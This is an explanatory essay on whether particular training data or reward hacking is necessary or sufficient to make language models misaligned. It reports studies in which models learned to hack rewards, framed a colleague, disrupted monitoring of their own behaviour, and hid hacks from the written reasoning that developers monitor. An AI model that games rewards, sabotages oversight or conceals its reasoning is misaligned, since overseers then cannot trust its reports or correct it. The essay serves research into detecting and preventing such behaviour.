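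The cue can be quite specific. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Someone who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

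Checking that a model has no misaligned behaviour in any context is much harder than checking that one run of the coding agent did not delete a test. A model in the "did not fail" column may just not have been tested with a prompt that reveals its misalignment. This makes some apparent counterexamples to sufficiency doubtful, but the low rates of misalignment on ordinary questions still refute any claim that training on insecure code always causes *visible* misalignment on those questions.

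The same problem affects attempts at repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, after which it behaved well on the normal questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, which is very low but above the original GPT-4o's rate of zero.

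### Misalignment without harmful data

Harmful training data isn't necessary for misalignment either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment after fine-tuning on aligned data, in experiments on four models and three tasks. The maths problems that Yan and colleagues used were also harmless. Their outcome was narrower than emergent misalignment, since they measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

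The maths training was not sufficient to make models comply with harmful requests more often. After training on one set of word problems, the rate of harmful compliance rose by 14.18 percentage points in Mixtral-8x7B and 11.28 in Mistral-7B, but fell slightly in two of the eight models. Reporting only the average increase would have hidden these exceptions.

Yan and colleagues then looked for a more specific cause. They rewrote the reasoning in the training examples to contain mental shortcuts, such as settling for easy confirmation of a first guess. All eight models complied more with harmful requests after training on it, but that doesn't show the shortcuts were sufficient, because compliance might have risen without them. The researchers also trained each model on reasoning with the shortcuts removed. Compliance was higher with the shortcuts than without them in seven of the eight models.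 The exception was OLMo2-1B, which rose by 0.29 points with the shortcuts and 1.00 without. Mixtral rose by 36.00 points with the shortcuts and 29.20 without, so most of its increase apparently had another cause. Comparing the trained models only with the untrained ones would therefore have overstated the shortcuts' effect.

### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting the reward for a task without doing the task, for instance by making a test program report a pass whatever the code does. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of the effects of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its own products. They taught a model about some hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents in its training data, and then trained it with reinforcement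 learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and it also began to behave in misaligned ways on tests unrelated to the coding tasks.

The documents alone didn't have this effect, so hacking seems to have been necessary in that recipe, but it doesn't seem to have been sufficient for the full effect. In some runs, the researchers changed the instructions during training to say that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. For example, if 20% of responses had been misaligned, between 2% and 5% would still be.

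Hacking was therefore not sufficient for most of the misalignment. The conditions that were sufficient included both hacking and instructions that did not permit it, much as insecure code had its full effect only when nobody had asked for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models associate hacking with bad behaviour in general, and that permission breaks the association. Hacking by itself may have caused some of the remaining 10% to 25%, but that misalignment could also have come from parts of the training that the permission did not cover.

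The reduction may be smaller in contexts that resemble the training, because the tests did not include the permissive instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made such answers acceptable. The model gave no misaligned answers when tested with a harmless instruction, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when tested with the original one. This was ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the result is only a reason to run the same check on Anthropic's models.

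In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce the study with open models. They found that models consistently learned to hack but did not consistently become misaligned. The table shows the four runs in which a model had learned about the hacks only from documents and then learned to use them. One test gave the model a chance to frame a colleague, and another gave it a chance to disrupt the monitoring of its behaviour.

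| Model and seed | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

For each model, the seed with more framing had less disruption of monitoring. A researcher who used only one seed and one test could have drawn quite different conclusions about how dangerous the hacking was, depending on which seed and test they chose.

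Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. The smaller Olmo model drifted somewhat towards misalignment even without hacking, so part of the rise in the table may be due to that drift. In two of the four models, the documents about hacking raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. Hacking may therefore not have been necessary for all the misalignment in the AISI models.

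The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, is the clearest counterexample. In an experiment that combined the documents with descriptions of the hacks in the prompt, the model learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell significantly. If this result is reliable, reward hacking can prevent some misalignment in one model while causing it in another, and the simple formulas for PN and PS would give only lower bounds.

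Their test of permissive instructions gave less clear results than Anthropic's. The smaller Olmo model learned to hack under all six versions of the instructions. The rates of framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring were highest under instructions that encouraged or allowed hacking, whereas Anthropic's result would suggest they should be lowest there. But each version had only one training run, and two runs with the same instructions but different seeds had differed by 26 percentage points on the framing test.

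Golechha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the differences, but have not tested them. The AISI experiments used only three hacks, which a model could memorise, and open models may associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. If either explanation is right, hacking causes broad misalignment only when a further condition is met.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

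Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. If training penalises a model for reasoning openly about a hack, the model may stop hacking, or it may hack without mentioning it. In a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) examines a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. The run was not part of any production model.

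| | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |

Features associated with hacking rose by 26% in the solutions, while signs of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. An engineer who looked only at the reasoning might have thought that the pressure was reducing the hacking. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. In that case, the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop must then have come from the model writing less about each hack or less about hacking in general.

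This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the pressure on the reasoning from the effects of everything else that changed during training. For example, models might mention their hacks less as the hacks become routine. Google therefore compared the run with a similar one in which the part of training that set the rewards had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in the first.

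If the unmentioned share would otherwise have stayed at 11.2%, PN is at least 0.69 and PS is at least 0.28. The pressure was then necessary for most of the unmentioned hacks at the end of the run, and sufficient to stop the model from mentioning more than a quarter of the hacks it would otherwise have mentioned. These figures assume that the hacks at the start and end were otherwise alike, but the model may have moved on to different hacks that needed less explanation.

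But Google compared only two training runs, one of each kind. The comparison shows that pressure on reasoning can hide hacking, which gives developers a strong reason to avoid such pressure. It doesn't show how often this would happen with other seeds, other models or weaker pressure. The pressure wasn't necessary for every unmentioned hack, since 11.2% of hacks already went unmentioned at the start. Golechha and colleagues found another possible cause of unmentioned hacks. A setting that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour during training seemed to produce more of them, though this study also compared only a few runs.

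Developers don't always have such a comparison. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of a model's reasoning to the system that set its rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic would need versions trained without the error to learn how it changed those models, and retraining three production models would be extremely expensive.

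### Tracing misalignment to particular examples

A dataset can contain thousands of examples, and developers would like to know which of them to remove. Data attribution gives each example a score for its influence on a behaviour. The usual theory starts from a formula for what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence = −gᵀH⁻¹e

Here g is the list of changes in the weights that would most increase the behaviour, e is the list that would most increase the model's error on the example, and H describes how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights to reduce the error. H is extremely large, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

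A simpler score measures only how closely the direction in which an example pushes the weights matches the direction that increases misalignment. If misalignment increases along (1, 0) and an example pushes the weights along (3, 4), the score is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. An example that pushes along (−1, 0) scores −1 and should reduce misalignment.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested such scores by retraining a model (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, using 12 seeds for each choice of which examples to remove.

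| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores were informative, since removing the same number of examples had opposite effects depending on which ones were removed. But removing the most influential fifth of the data eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment, because a small part of the data was enough to cause it. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. So hardly any individual example was necessary for the misalignment, even though the dataset as a whole was. Any one batch of that size could be removed with little effect because the others would remain, just as an OR gate stays on when one of several active inputs is turned off.

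Removing the examples ranked least influential made the model more misaligned, so in the full dataset they were reducing misalignment. Yet training on those examples alone still produced a misaligned model. An example can therefore be part of a set sufficient for misalignment and also reduce the effect of a stronger example, so a developer can't conclude from a low influence score that data is safe.

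The ranking also depends on the model. Models from three families classified broadly the same advice as harmful, but the most influential examples differed between them, and each model's scores worked best for that model. *Concept Influence* (2026) used the same check, retraining on several datasets that included insecure code and bad medical advice, and also found that some misaligned examples matter more than others.

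Without such checks, attribution can find the wrong thing. Nautiyal knew which answers had earned the bonus for QZXBT, and tested whether several methods could find them. On the first seed, 40% of the answers selected by the standard method had earned the bonus, compared with 9% for guessing. But ranking the answers by the size of their push on the weights, without any reference to QZXBT, did about as well, at 42%. In this kind of training, the weights change only when some answers to a prompt earn more than others, and the bonus created such differences. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something. Within those steps, none of them did much better than chance at finding which answers had earned the bonus.

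Nautiyal also scored individual answers, controlling for their fluency. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, one model scored 0.624 with one batch of generated answers and 0.526 with another, so whether the method seemed to work depended on the batch. Attribution is therefore useful for deciding which data to remove in a retraining experiment, but it cannot replace the experiment.

### Sufficient in one recipe

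A developer could fairly reply that most of these counterexamples don't concern them. They have one starting model, one training method and one mixture of data, and they want to know whether adding a certain dataset will make the model misbehave. If the model misbehaves every time they add it, the dataset is sufficient in that recipe, in the same sense that Mackie's short circuit was sufficient in that house. Flawed code for a security class would have been harmless, but that doesn't matter to them because their dataset isn't from a security class. They can leave the dataset out without learning what else the sufficient set contains.

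This is a good reply, and it sets a test that researchers can pass. But supporting the claim that a dataset misaligns a model every time takes more runs than most studies have. If a dataset misaligned a model in three runs out of three, the true rate could be as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level. With seven out of seven, it could be as low as 65%. A developer would need 59 runs without an exception to show, at the same confidence level, that the dataset misaligns the model at least 95% of the time.

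Fewer runs may be enough when the results are close together. If three seeds give misalignment rates of 19%, 20% and 21%, a fourth is unlikely to give zero. But some behaviours vary much more between runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing biographical clues to Hitler, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They later prompted the models to be funny when roleplaying and asked their names. Some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed to be him up to 90% of the time.

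The training recipe also has to stay the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that changing the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task did not produce better-aligned models that learned the task equally well, so that part of the recipe may not matter much. But the original models' activations on the test questions could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. Whether the data is sufficient therefore depends partly on the starting model, which developers often replace.

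A published result is also a poor guide to a new training recipe because researchers who try to produce misalignment and fail may be less likely to publish. The literature would then consist mostly of cases where the model misbehaved, like the investigator's 40 transcripts.

Developers may be able to learn more from the training runs they already do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could show that a trait is spreading, and suggest why, before a run has finished. To confirm the suspected cause, a developer would still have to change it and train again.

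They would probably do this on a smaller model first. The result would apply to the full-sized model only if the differences between the two training recipes didn't matter. But in the experiments with insecure code, the starting model, the training method and the other training data all mattered a great deal.
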